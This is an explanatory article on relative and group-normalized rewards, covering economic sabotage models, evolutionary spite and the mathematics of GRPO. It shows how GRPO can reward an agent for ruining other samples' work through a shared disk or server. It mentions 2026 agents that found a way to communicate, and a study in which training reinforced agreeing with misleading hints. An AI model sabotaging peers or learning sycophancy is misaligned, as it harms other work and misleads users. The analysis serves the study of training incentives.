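# Relative and group-normalized rewards in training populations: when they encourage sabotage and when they do not

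## Absolute and relative scores

Relative scoring judges an agent by comparing its result with those of others. Schools do it when they grade on a curve, firms when they promote the year's best salesperson, and chess federations when they rate players. AI developers do it when they have a language model answer the same question several times and then train it towards the answers that beat the average. Natural selection is similar when the next generation has a limited number of places, because one animal's descendants can then become more numerous only if another's become fewer. An absolute reward depends only on the agent's own result, measured against a fixed standard. Examples include the result of a driving test and a wage paid per kilo of fruit.

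A relative score may go up because the agent improved or because the others got worse. If the agent can make them worse, the score can reward it for doing so. Economists have modelled this since the 1980s as sabotage, an action taken to lower a comparator's result. A comparator is anyone or anything the agent is scored against. Biologists study a related behaviour, spite, which harms the actor but harms another more. How often either occurs is an empirical question, but we can work out much of when to expect them from arithmetic.

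### Reward, policy, update and selection

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns an agent's observations into actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Each adjustment is an update. One complete attempt at a task is a sample (many papers call it a rollout).

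Most such algorithms subtract a reference value, called a baseline, from the raw reward. As Bista (2026) explains in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the result measures how good an outcome was compared with what was expected, rather than how good it was on its own. With a baseline of 50, an agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned 53 and less likely to repeat actions that earned 47, though both rewards are positive. The score is relative to other agents when the baseline is their average result, but not when it is a prediction from a separate network or the agent's own past average.

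Selection works on a population rather than one network. A breeder, a programmer or a natural environment keeps some candidates, copies them with small variations, and eliminates the rest. No candidate has to learn during its lifetime. Updates and selection both make high-scoring behaviour more common, so the choice of score matters in the same way for both.

### One set of results under six schemes

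Suppose four agents sit a test with 100 marks and get 71, 53, 47 and 29.

| Agent | Absolute reward | Own result minus average of the other three | Rank | Winner-takes-all prize | Matches won, if each pair plays | Group-normalized advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | +28 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1.4 |
| B | 53 | +4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | +0.2 |
| C | 47 | −4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 |
| D | 29 | −28 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.4 |

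An agent's difference from the others' average reflects the size of the gaps between agents. Rank shows only their order, and a winner-takes-all tournament shows only which agent is best. Elo ratings, which come from chess, are updated after each match based on the result, and the difference between two agents' ratings predicts each one's chance of winning. A would end with the highest rating and D with the lowest, and the margin of victory would not affect the ratings.

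The last column shows the group-relative advantage, the score that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses to train language models. It is a sample's reward minus its group's average, often divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 15. *OR Else* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a positive advantage means the response scored above the group's average and a negative one means it scored below.

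Now suppose B sabotages A's test, lowering A's score from 71 to 41. B still scores 53, so its absolute reward is unchanged. But its difference from the others' average rises from 4 to 14, and its group-normalized advantage rises from 0.2 to about 1.2. B also takes first place, the prize and a third match. If B had lowered A's score by only 10 marks, B's difference from the average would still have risen by 3.3, but its rank, prize and match wins would not have changed. Schemes that depend on order reward harm only when it changes the order or makes a change more likely.

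Rewards based on rank also make some rivals better targets for sabotage than others. When the reward is the difference from the average, B gains as much from taking 10 marks off A as from taking 10 marks off D. In a tournament with one prize, B's gain depends on which rival loses the marks. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economics literature, considers a contestant who believes that one rival is certain to beat all the other rivals. Sabotaging anyone else cannot change who wins, so the contestant directs all sabotage at the ablest rival. If everyone except the last contestant gets a prize, contestants do better to sabotage weak rivals so as not to finish last themselves.

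### Why designers use comparisons

If the examiner sets a harder paper and all four agents lose 20 marks, their absolute rewards fall but their relative scores in the table stay the same. The main attraction of relative scores is that they cancel difficulty and luck that everyone shares, which leaves a better measure of what each agent contributed. *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers* (Gibbons and Murphy, 1989) tested whether company boards reason this way. It found that chief executives' pay rises and chances of keeping their jobs increased with their own firm's performance and decreased with the performance of the industry and the market, as expected if boards subtract the part of performance that firms share.

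In language-model training, some questions are far harder than others, and all answers to a question share its difficulty. GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same question. According to *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning, this focus on differences within the group keeps the training signal reliable even when rewards are sparse. Comparing answers this way also removes the need for a separate network to predict the expected reward.

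Comparisons also work without a fixed scale. Chess has no natural unit of skill, but anyone can record who won. Doubling every mark in the table would not change the ranks, the match results or the group-normalized advantages, so a designer who uses those scores need not decide what a mark is worth.

All this depends on the other agents' results being informative but not manipulable, a condition stated in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion* (Bloomfield, Marvao and Spagnolo, 2020). The most informative comparators tend to be reachable comparators, meaning that the scored agent can change their results by its own actions. A firm's direct competitors are the rivals most exposed to the same luck, but the firm can also hurt them, for instance with a ruinous price war. Distant companies are safe from the firm, but their results are less informative about the luck it had.

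Gibbons and Murphy had thought sabotage among chief executives unlikely, because they have little contact with one another. Bloomfield and colleagues tested this using illegal cartels, whose members agree on prices or volumes and so give up much of their freedom to attack each other. Cartel members were about 60% more likely than other firms to pay their chief executives on relative performance, and about 130% more likely in concentrated industries, where one firm can do its rivals most damage. That difference could have some other cause, since firms choose whether to join a cartel. It is harder to attribute to such a cause the finding that members were roughly five times as likely as usual to drop relative pay in the year when authorities ended their cartel. Pay relative to a broad index such as the S&P 500 showed no such pattern, which is consistent with the sabotage explanation because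 a single firm can do little to lower the index.

### The accounting rule

For the difference from the average, the whole matter reduces to one line:

relative score = own result − average of the comparators' results

An action raises an agent's relative score if its effect on the agent's own result exceeds its average effect on the comparators' results. An agent can therefore raise its relative score with an action that lowers its own result, as long as the action lowers the comparators' results by more on average.

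Suppose an action lowers the actor's score by 1 and one rival's score by 3. Under absolute reward, the actor always loses 1. If the reward is instead the actor's score minus the average score of *n* rivals, that average falls by 3/*n*, so the actor's reward changes by 3/*n* − 1.

| Number of rivals | Change in absolute reward | Change in relative score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +2 |
| 2 | −1 | +0.5 |
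| 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 10 | −1 | −0.7 |

The action raises the actor's relative score when there are one or two rivals, leaves it unchanged when there are three, and lowers it when there are more. The reverse is true of helping. An action that earns the actor 1 and gives one rival 3 raises the actor's absolute reward but lowers its relative score when there are only one or two rivals.

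The ultimatum game, a standard experiment in economics, illustrates the case of a single rival. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Someone who refuses 2 out of 10 gives up 2 but costs the proposer 8, and so ends up even with the proposer instead of 6 behind. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) treats such refusals as spite that can evolve when players maximize the difference between payoffs. It also concludes more broadly that evolution in a small, finite population need not end at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can raise their own payoff by changing alone.

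Economists have a slightly different explanation for why sabotage declines as the number of contestants grows. Chowdhury and Gürtler credit Kai Konrad with the argument that extra effort improves a contestant's chances against every opponent, while sabotaging one rival improves them only against that rival. The sabotage also benefits all the other contestants, without any effort on their part. Effort therefore becomes more attractive relative to sabotage in a larger field.

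The argument fails when one action can harm every rival. If the action in the example lowers the score of each of the *n* rivals by 3, their average also falls by 3, and the saboteur's relative score rises by 2 whatever the value of *n*. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a laboratory tournament by Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch in which sabotage reduced the output of all opponents, and the size of the tournament did not affect how much people sabotaged.

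The effect of sabotage on a relative score therefore depends on the share of comparators the agent can reach. If the action lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and the reward of each of *k* reachable comparators out of *n* by 3, the score changes by 3*k*/*n* − 1. Ireland's *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (2006), following work by the economist Mark Schaffer, uses the same weight in a model of competing strategies. Agents play in small separate groups but compare themselves with the whole population, and a new strategy spreads if its user earns more than the average of everyone else. One numerical case has two pairs of players. A newcomer in one pair ends with −1 and its opponent with −10, while the players in the other pair get 2 each. The others' average is −2, so the newcomer's strategy can spread even though it made a loss. Ireland doubts that a healthy firm would copy a bankrupt one,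 and adds a variant in which only survivors' strategies can spread. In that variant, this newcomer's strategy does not spread.

Two of the protections that Chowdhury and Gürtler list reduce the share of rivals an employee can sabotage or make sabotage harder. A firm can consider outside candidates, whose performance insiders cannot affect, for a promotion, or it can put competing employees in different locations.

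The rule is exact only for the difference from the average. Subtracting a group mean that includes the agent's own result, as GRPO does, shrinks every gain and loss in the same proportion, so it doesn't change whether an action raises or lowers the agent's score. Dividing by the standard deviation can change that. If A in the first table takes 20 marks off D, A's lead over the others' average grows from 28 to about 35, but the group's standard deviation grows by a larger proportion, so A's normalized advantage falls from 1.4 to about 1.15. For ranks, prizes and Elo ratings, the rule is a guide to the direction of the incentive, and the details depend on which results are close enough to swap places.

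### Three ways to raise a relative score

An agent can raise its relative score by doing better, by making a comparator it can affect do worse, or by benefiting from who its comparators are and how they are judged. Gibbons and Murphy give examples of the last two, writing that relative pay encourages workers to sabotage their co-workers' measured performance and to apply for jobs where the co-workers are inept.

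Having inept co-workers differs from sabotage because it can raise an agent's relative score without harming anyone or changing anyone's result. B scores +4 in its own group. If another agent of D's standard took A's place, B would score +18 with the same 53 marks. An agent can also gain by influencing the judge. An employee who spends the week flattering or bribing the manager who decides on promotions may overtake a colleague whose work is as good as before. Safeguards against sabotage, such as keeping competitors apart, don't address either problem.

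Gibbons and Murphy's list also includes collusion. If all workers agree to slack off equally, their relative scores don't change, and they gain by saving effort rather than by scoring higher. The designer, who sees only relative scores, has no sign that output has fallen.

### What a scheme reinforces and what an agent intends

Chowdhury and Gürtler define sabotage as deliberate and distinguish it from punishment and plain nastiness by its motive, the material gain from winning. The definition suits employees and football teams, but it fits less well in other cases, because a scoring scheme can make harmful behaviour common without anyone intending harm.

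Heydon (2023), in *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*, analyses and extends a model by the philosophers Patrick Forber and Rory Smead in which individuals do no planning. Each individual belongs to one of two fixed types. A prosocial individual gives its partner a benefit *b*. A spiteful one gives up an amount *a* to withhold that benefit, which leaves the partner with a baseline of 1. Selection favours the spiteful type when *b* > *a*(*N* − 1) + 1, where *N* is the size of the population. This is equivalent to (*b* − 1)/(*N* − 1) > *a*, which means that the harm, spread over everyone else, must exceed the spiteful individual's own loss. With a harm of 3 and a loss of 1, there must be fewer than three others, as in the accounting example. Spite can be favoured because no individual meets itself, so a spiteful individual's spite falls on everyone else and never on itself. In a population of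 100 with a loss of 0.1, the benefit would have to exceed 10.9. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, note that the standard equation for evolving strategies rules out spite, and they restore it by basing selection on local outcomes instead of on the state of the whole population.

Whether to call the result spite depends on which payoff one counts. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, derive the same kind of condition for animals that harm others indiscriminately, with the harm again divided by *N* − 1. They argue that such harm is selfish because, although the animal produces fewer offspring, those offspring face less competition and it ends up with more surviving to adulthood. Similarly, the actor in the earlier example loses 1 in absolute reward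 but gains in the score that determines who multiplies. In their model of animals that seize more territory than they need, the territory size that evolves is inversely proportional to population size, so halving the population doubles the territory.

In reinforcement learning, too, a policy can harm a rival without aiming to. An update reinforces the actions that came before a high score, regardless of why the policy took them. A policy that blocks a rival by accident, and scores well because of it, becomes more likely to block rivals, even if it has no representation of the rival or the score. But an action that would raise a policy's score under the accounting rule gets no reinforcement if no policy in the population tries it.

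People can also deliberately harm others when the scheme does not reward it. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment by Gary Charness, David Masclet and Marie Claire Villeval in which participants earned a fixed wage. When the experimenters told participants how they ranked and let them spend resources to spoil other people's work, some did.

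## Language-model samples compared within a group

Unlike the people in that last experiment, the samples that GRPO compares ordinarily cannot spoil one another's work. Each is a separate answer to the same question, and the policy writes it without access to the others. GRPO scores every sample against its group, but when samples cannot affect one another, subtracting the group's average gives the same expected update as an absolute reward. The proof takes a few lines and also shows what changes when samples can affect one another.

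### From a prompt to an update

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced GRPO in its 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*. The usual method at the time, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the expected reward and uses that prediction as the baseline. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that a critic takes a lot of compute to train and memory to store when models write long chains of reasoning. GRPO needs no critic because it uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

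GRPO spread in 2025 with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes how DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero with GRPO alone, without showing it worked examples beforehand. It also presents an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that the share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing power used for reinforcement learning and other training after the initial text-prediction stage rose from 5% in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. These figures cover all such training, not only GRPO.

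In one GRPO step, the policy generates *G* answers to a prompt, such as a maths problem. DeepSeekMath used 64, and 8 or 16 are common. A checker gives each answer a reward, often 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get group-relative advantages, which it uses to update the policy. Full versions of GRPO also limit how much a single update can change an answer's probability, and penalize the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training.

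Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

Several related methods change one of these steps:

- RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) subtracts the average of the other samples and does not divide by the standard deviation.
- Dr. GRPO (GRPO Done Right) subtracts the mean of the whole group and does not divide either.
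- DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) divides as GRPO does, but discards groups in which all rewards are equal.

### Why subtracting the average does no harm among isolated samples

Suppose the first sample in a group is the answer *y*₁, with reward *R*₁. The policy gives this answer with probability π(*y*₁), and moving the network's parameters in the direction *s*₁ = ∇ log π(*y*₁) makes it more likely. REINFORCE, the oldest method of this kind, moves the parameters by *R*₁ × *s*₁. On average, this product is the gradient of the expected reward, the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest.

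Subtracting the average reward of the other samples, *b*₁, from *R*₁ changes the update to (*R*₁ − *b*₁) × *s*₁. The removed term, *b*₁ × *s*₁, is zero on average, which we can show in three steps.

1. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, whatever the parameters are. If a change makes some answers more likely, it makes others less likely by the same total. Averaged over the answers the policy gives, *s*₁ is therefore zero. In symbols, Σ π(*y*) ∇ log π(*y*) = Σ ∇π(*y*) = ∇1 = 0.
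2. If the policy draws its samples independently, the first answer carries no information about the rewards of the others. The average of the product *b*₁ × *s*₁ is then the average of *b*₁ times the average of *s*₁.
3. The second of those averages is zero, so the product is zero too.

The subtraction therefore changes the noise in the updates but not their average. For example, a policy might have a single parameter and give either of two answers with probability one half. The first answer earns 101 and the second 100, and *s* is +0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. Without a baseline, a single sample moves the parameter by +50.5 or −50. The average is +0.25, which correctly favours the better answer, but each update is about two hundred times larger than that, and half of the updates have the wrong sign. With a baseline of 100.5, either answer moves the parameter by exactly +0.25.

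Zhou and colleagues state the condition precisely. A baseline may depend on the prompt, but given the prompt it must be independent of the sample and the sample's reward. The average of the other samples meets this condition, whereas the mean of the whole group does not, since it includes the sample's own reward. As with the accounting rule, this changes only the scale:

*R*₁ − group mean = (*G* − 1)/*G* × (*R*₁ − average of the others)

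For the first of the four answers above, the left side is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The average of the other three is 1/3, so the right side is 3/4 × 2/3, which is also 0.5. With 64 samples, the factor is 63/64 instead of 3/4. The factor is the same for every sample in the group, so a slightly larger learning rate (the size of each step) makes up for it. It also disappears if the algorithm then divides by the standard deviation. In *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025) prove that RLOO's advantages, once standardized, are equivalent to GRPO's.

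The main result in Zhou and colleagues concerns a simplified GRPO without that division. They show that its update is an average over all pairs of samples, in which each pair contributes

½ × (*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ) × (*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ)

Each pair thus shifts probability from the lower-reward answer to the higher-reward one, in proportion to the gap in reward. Statisticians call an average of this form a U-statistic and have studied its errors since the 1940s. The authors use this theory to compare GRPO with an ideal algorithm that knows the true expected reward for every prompt. GRPO's mean squared error is the ideal algorithm's error, which shrinks as 1/*G*, plus a remainder that shrinks as 1/*G*². They consider the remainder negligible for DeepSeekMath's groups of 64 samples. Larger groups are not always better, because a fixed number of samples then covers fewer prompts.

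A policy cannot increase its total advantage by writing deliberately bad answers to make its good ones stand out, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. If three of four answers fail, the successful one gets an advantage of +1.73, compared with +1 when two fail. But each of the three failures gets −0.58, and the update makes answers like them less likely.

An isolated sample also gains nothing by trying to sabotage the others. If the policy uses half an answer to try to mislead other solvers, none of them reads it. Their average reward doesn't change, and the wasted effort can only lower the sample's own reward. An absolute reward would discourage the attempt by the same amount.

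### When samples can affect one another

The second step of the proof fails if one sample can change another's reward. Suppose the samples are agents that share a computer, and the first can delete the second's files. The average of *R*₂ × *s*₁ is then no longer zero. It equals the rate at which the second sample's expected reward changes when the first sample's behaviour changes and everyone else's stays the same. Subtracting the others' average therefore subtracts a share of the first sample's effect on each of them:

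expected update from one sample = effect on its own reward − (sum of its effects on the others' rewards)/(*G* − 1)

This is the same accounting rule with *G* − 1 comparators, but here it describes the direction in which training moves the policy. The main consideration in choosing a scheme is how much weight it gives to other samples' rewards.

| What the algorithm reinforces | Weight on own reward | Weight on each other sample's reward |
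|---|---|---|
| Absolute reward, with a baseline from outside the group | 1 | 0 |
| Own reward minus the average of the others | 1 | −1/(*G* − 1) |
| Team reward (the sum of all rewards) | 1 | +1 |

A baseline from outside the group could be a critic's prediction or the average reward from separate runs that the sample cannot affect. The next table applies the weights to four kinds of action in a group of four samples.

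| Action | Effect on own reward | Effect on each of the three others | Absolute | Relative | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works better alone | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Takes a shared resource | +1 | −1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Sabotages everyone at a cost | −1 | −3 | −1 | +2 | −10 |
| Helps everyone at a cost | −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |

All three schemes agree on the first action. They always agree when samples cannot affect one another, because every weight in the last column of the first table then multiplies zero. They disagree about the other actions. An absolute reward reinforces taking the shared resource less strongly than the relative score does, and only the relative score reinforces the costly sabotage.

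These samples are also copies of one policy, so updating one updates them all. If training makes costly sabotage universal in this example, every copy loses 1 from its own action and 9 from the actions of the other three, for a total loss of 10. Only the team reward measures the combined outcome for the copies. However, it cannot be compared within the team, because every member has the same team reward and subtracting the group's mean leaves zero for everyone. A designer has to compare the team with other teams or with some outside prediction. The same choice arises when several language models train together in games and markets.

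Full GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. The four samples that earned 1, 1, 0 and 0 show the effect. Suppose the first one solves the problem whatever else it does.

| What else the first sample does | Rewards | Absolute reward minus an outside baseline of 0.5 | Own reward minus average of the others | GRPO advantage | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.5 | +0.67 | +1 | 2 |
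| Ruins the second answer | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.5 | +1 | +1.73 | 1 |
| Gives the third sample the answer | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.5 | +0.33 | +0.58 | 3 |
| Gives everyone the answer | 1, 1, 1, 1 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Although the sample's own result is the same in every row, GRPO reinforces it 73% more strongly if it makes one competitor fail, and not at all if it shares the answer with all of them.

Sabotage can raise a sample's average advantage here even if it makes that sample more likely to fail. Ruining the second answer might take time and sometimes cause the first sample to fail too, in which case all four rewards are 0 and so is the first sample's advantage. Across both outcomes, its average advantage is 1.73 times its chance of succeeding, which exceeds the +1 it would get by leaving the others alone if that chance is above 58%. The incentive also applies to samples that fail. If the third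 sample, which earned 0, ruins the first, the third sample's advantage rises from −1 to −0.58.

Ruining one competitor matters less in a larger group, as under the accounting rule. When *k* of *G* samples are correct, each correct one has an advantage of √((*G* − *k*)/*k*). With 32 of 64 correct, the advantage is 1, and it rises to only 1.03 if one correct sample ruins another. If it could ruin all 31 of the others, its advantage would be √63, or about 7.9. Under GRPO, an agent that can reach a file or server on which every sample depends can therefore gain more from sabotage in a large group.

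Whether GRPO samples are isolated from each other depends on the computers that run them, not on GRPO's formula. A maths answer marked by a program has no contact with the other samples in its group. An agent that runs commands may share a disk, a network or a test server with other samples, and in 2026 some of OpenAI's agents did find a way to communicate. Agent tasks also take longer and involve more turns, each of which is a chance to touch something that other samples use. Lambert shows figures from Microsoft AI in which a typical maths or science sample takes 7 minutes and a single turn, while a typical software engineering sample takes 93 minutes and 249 turns.

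Lambert notes that developers rely heavily on language models to grade answers when no program can check them. If such a grader reads a whole group side by side, text in one answer could also lower another's marks, even though each was generated without access to the other. Grading each answer separately against a fixed standard prevents this.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

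The independence proof covers the subtraction but not the division by the group's standard deviation, which depends on the sample's own reward as well as the others' and differs from prompt to prompt. Dividing by it changes what the policy learns even when the samples are isolated from one another.

For a reward of 1 or 0, let *p* be the policy's success rate on a prompt. The standard deviation of the reward is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). In a very large group, the measured value is close to this for all samples, so the division multiplies the prompt's average update by 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). This weight is the derivative of 2 arcsin(√*p*):

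d/d*p* [2 arcsin(√*p*)] = 2 × 1/√(1 − *p*) × 1/(2√*p*) = 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*))

The version without division therefore maximizes the average success rate, while GRPO with large groups maximizes the average of 2 arcsin(√*p*), a result that Zhou and colleagues credit to Davis and Recht. Both functions rise with *p*, so GRPO still rewards correct answers more than wrong ones on every prompt. The arcsine curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so the same gain in success rate adds more to the objective on very hard and very easy prompts. Raising a success rate from 50% to 51% adds 0.02, while raising it from 1% to 2% adds 0.083, about four times as much.

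The effect is considerably weaker in real groups because they are finite. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives exact formulas for any group size. The table applies them to groups of eight, using a simple model in which each prompt has one parameter that sets its success rate.

| Success rate *p* | Weight in a very large group | Weight in a group of 8 | Chance that all 8 rewards are equal | Chance that all 64 rewards are equal |
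|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.8% | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 92% | 53% |

In the large-group limit, a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time has five times the weight of one it solves half the time. With eight samples, it has only 1.4 times the weight, because all eight attempts at such a prompt usually fail (fourth column). When they do, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. The same happens when all attempts succeed. The chance of either outcome is *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ.

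Bay and Yearick show that the update from one group equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average directions of its correct and incorrect answers. For a given difference, the update is largest when half the answers are correct, so these weights do not imply that hard prompts drive training. Without the division, the update depends on the square of the standard deviation and shrinks even faster as the share of correct answers moves away from half. Dividing therefore reduces a disadvantage that hard prompts already have.

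Bay and Yearick measured this effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with measured success rates. Division raised the share of the training signal that came from problems with extreme success rates from 13.9% to 24.7%. With eight samples per group, 44% of groups would have equal rewards. They also trained a simple simulated policy on 6,000 prompts, and it improved on the hardest ones under GRPO but stalled on them under Dr. GRPO. The researchers who proposed Dr. GRPO had described the extra weight as a bias and removed it for that reason. A designer who cares about the average success rate has reason to drop the division, while one who wants progress on rarely solved problems may prefer to keep it.

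Groups with equal rewards are common in agent training as well. In *Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026), a language model with 7 billion parameters attempted household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, with eight samples per task. In 25 of 100 groups every sample failed, and in 14 every sample succeeded. Such groups also make the update smaller, because the algorithm averages over all samples in a batch, including those with zero advantage. If half the samples have zero advantage, the update is half as large as it would be without them. Zhai and Wang stopped a group early when the first ten actions of its samples were nearly identical. Training finished 10.7% sooner, and the model did slightly better on unseen tasks.

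These zeros also mean that if samples could share answers and all succeeded, the policy would get no update from that prompt, so sharing would not be reinforced. A group in which every sample failed would also produce no update.

### Which preferences GRPO combines

Most training of this kind balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out the policy at which the two balance and further training changes nothing. They compare it with standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a network trained on people's choices between answers supplies an absolute reward.

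Under RLHF, the final probability of an answer is proportional to its reference-model probability times e^(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. Statisticians call this logarithmic pooling. Under GRPO, the final probability is the reference-model probability times 1/(1 − *A*/β), where *A* is the answer's expected advantage when compared with answers from the final policy. As the policy improves, its answers become harder to beat and a good answer's advantage shrinks, which determines where training settles.

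Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, each group has two samples, and β is 0.04, the default in a widely used training library from Hugging Face. If the reference model gives the right answer 10% of the time, the formula predicts that the final policy will give it about 96% of the time. The right answer's expected advantage is then only about 0.036, because the other sample is usually also right and gets the same reward. Raising the reward for the right answer from 1 to 10 would change nothing, since dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. Under RLHF with the same β and rewards of 1 and 0, the odds of the right answer would grow by a factor of e²⁵, about 72 billion, and a reward of 10 would make that factor larger.

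Group size also affects which answer GRPO favors. In a group of two with unequal rewards, the advantages are always +1 and −1, however large the gap. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO then reinforces whichever answer wins more pairwise comparisons. In a very large group, it reinforces the answer with the higher expected reward, scaled by the standard deviation.

When rewards are noisy, a normalized relative score can favour a different answer from the one an absolute reward would favour, even if the samples do not interact. Suppose answer X always earns 3, while answer Y earns 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Y has the higher average, 4 against 3, but X beats Y 60% of the time. GRPO therefore favours X with groups of two and Y with very large groups. If GRPO did not divide by the group's standard deviation, it would favour Y with groups of two as well, because the size of the gap between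 rewards would count.

Vojnovic and Yun attribute the departure from logarithmic pooling to the form of GRPO's penalty. DeepSeek designed the penalty to estimate the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two policies are, but at the balance point it acts like that divergence with the policies swapped. Correcting the penalty restores logarithmic pooling, and no longer dividing by the group's standard deviation restores RLHF's reward term, so the two changes together give the same result as RLHF.

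### Which traits become more common

A reward for correct answers also changes traits that the designer never scored, such as politeness, length or a habit of agreeing with the user. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during a run. The researchers verified it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. They aim to replace qualitative arguments about why misaligned traits spread with quantities that people can compare and test, so that developers can address the cause.

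Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for the same kind of change. For each possible answer, let ω be its probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the trait is a fixed property of the answer's text, then

change in the trait's average level = covariance of ω and the trait

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Biologists use it in the Price equation to describe how selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next, and the same formula applies to a policy update. Suppose a policy gives four answers with probability 25% each, and an update raises the two correct ones to 30% each and lowers the two wrong ones to 20% each. If both correct answers are polite and the wrong ones are not, the probability of a polite answer rises from 50% to 60%, even though the checker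 did not score politeness. If one correct answer and one wrong answer are polite, it stays at 50%.

Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They first confirmed it in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, where they could calculate every probability exactly. The reward depended only on an answer's quality. Under GRPO, traits that correlated positively with quality became more common, and traits that correlated negatively became rarer. A trait that appeared in none of the possible answers could not spread.

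They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question had four options and a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the hints were right during training, from 10% to 90%. Afterwards they showed the model questions with wrong hints and measured how much more often it chose a wrong option when the hint suggested that option. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. During training, answers that agreed with the hint were often correct, so the updates that reinforced correct answers also reinforced agreement. The sum of the covariances from each update closely matched the measured change.

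That result comes from one very small model and a shortcut that the researchers planted, so it is weak evidence of how often hitchhiking occurs in large training runs. The formula is general and also applies to sabotage. When samples are isolated, an attempt at sabotage cannot raise the advantage of the answer containing it. Such attempts become more common only if they happen to occur in answers that score well for other reasons, as they would under an absolute reward. When samples can affect one another, a successful attempt directly raises the saboteur's advantage, so training can spread sabotage even if saboteurs are no better at the task than other samples.

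## Rank-based selection among candidates that never meet

GRPO compares answers from one policy. Other methods make many variants of the policy, score each on the task, and favour the ones that do best. If each variant works alone, it cannot lower another's score, so sabotage gains nothing, as with isolated language-model samples. But a scheme that rewards high ranks can still favour a variant with a low average score if it sometimes scores well by chance.

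### How evolution strategies work

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies in the 1960s and 1970s. The early versions kept and copied the best candidates. Versions for neural networks usually keep a single set of parameters and use the candidates only to decide which way to move it.

1. Make *N* copies of the network and add different random noise to the parameters of each.
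2. Run each copy alone on the task and record its score.
3. Turn the scores into weights, with higher weights for better scores.
4. Multiply each copy's noise by its weight, average the results, and move the original parameters a small step in that direction.

In symbols, the update is θ ← θ + α × (1/*N*) × Σ *w*ᵢεᵢ, where θ stands for the parameters, εᵢ for a copy's noise, *w*ᵢ for its weight and α for the step size. A parameter goes up if the copies whose noise raised it mostly have positive weights. The method needs only scores, so it works even when nobody can calculate a gradient. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that the computers running the copies need to exchange only one number per copy.

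The weights can be the raw scores or the scores minus the average of the other candidates. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that, for a recent version of the method, subtracting this average does not change the expected update. The same is true for isolated language-model samples.

### What rank weights keep and discard

Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, use only the order of the scores. The candidate in place *k* out of *N* gets the weight

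max(0, ln(*N*/2 + 1) − ln *k*)/*S* − 1/*N*

where *S* is the sum of the max(…) terms over all places. With ten candidates, the first five places get about +0.33, +0.16, +0.07, 0 and −0.06, and the last five get −0.10 each.

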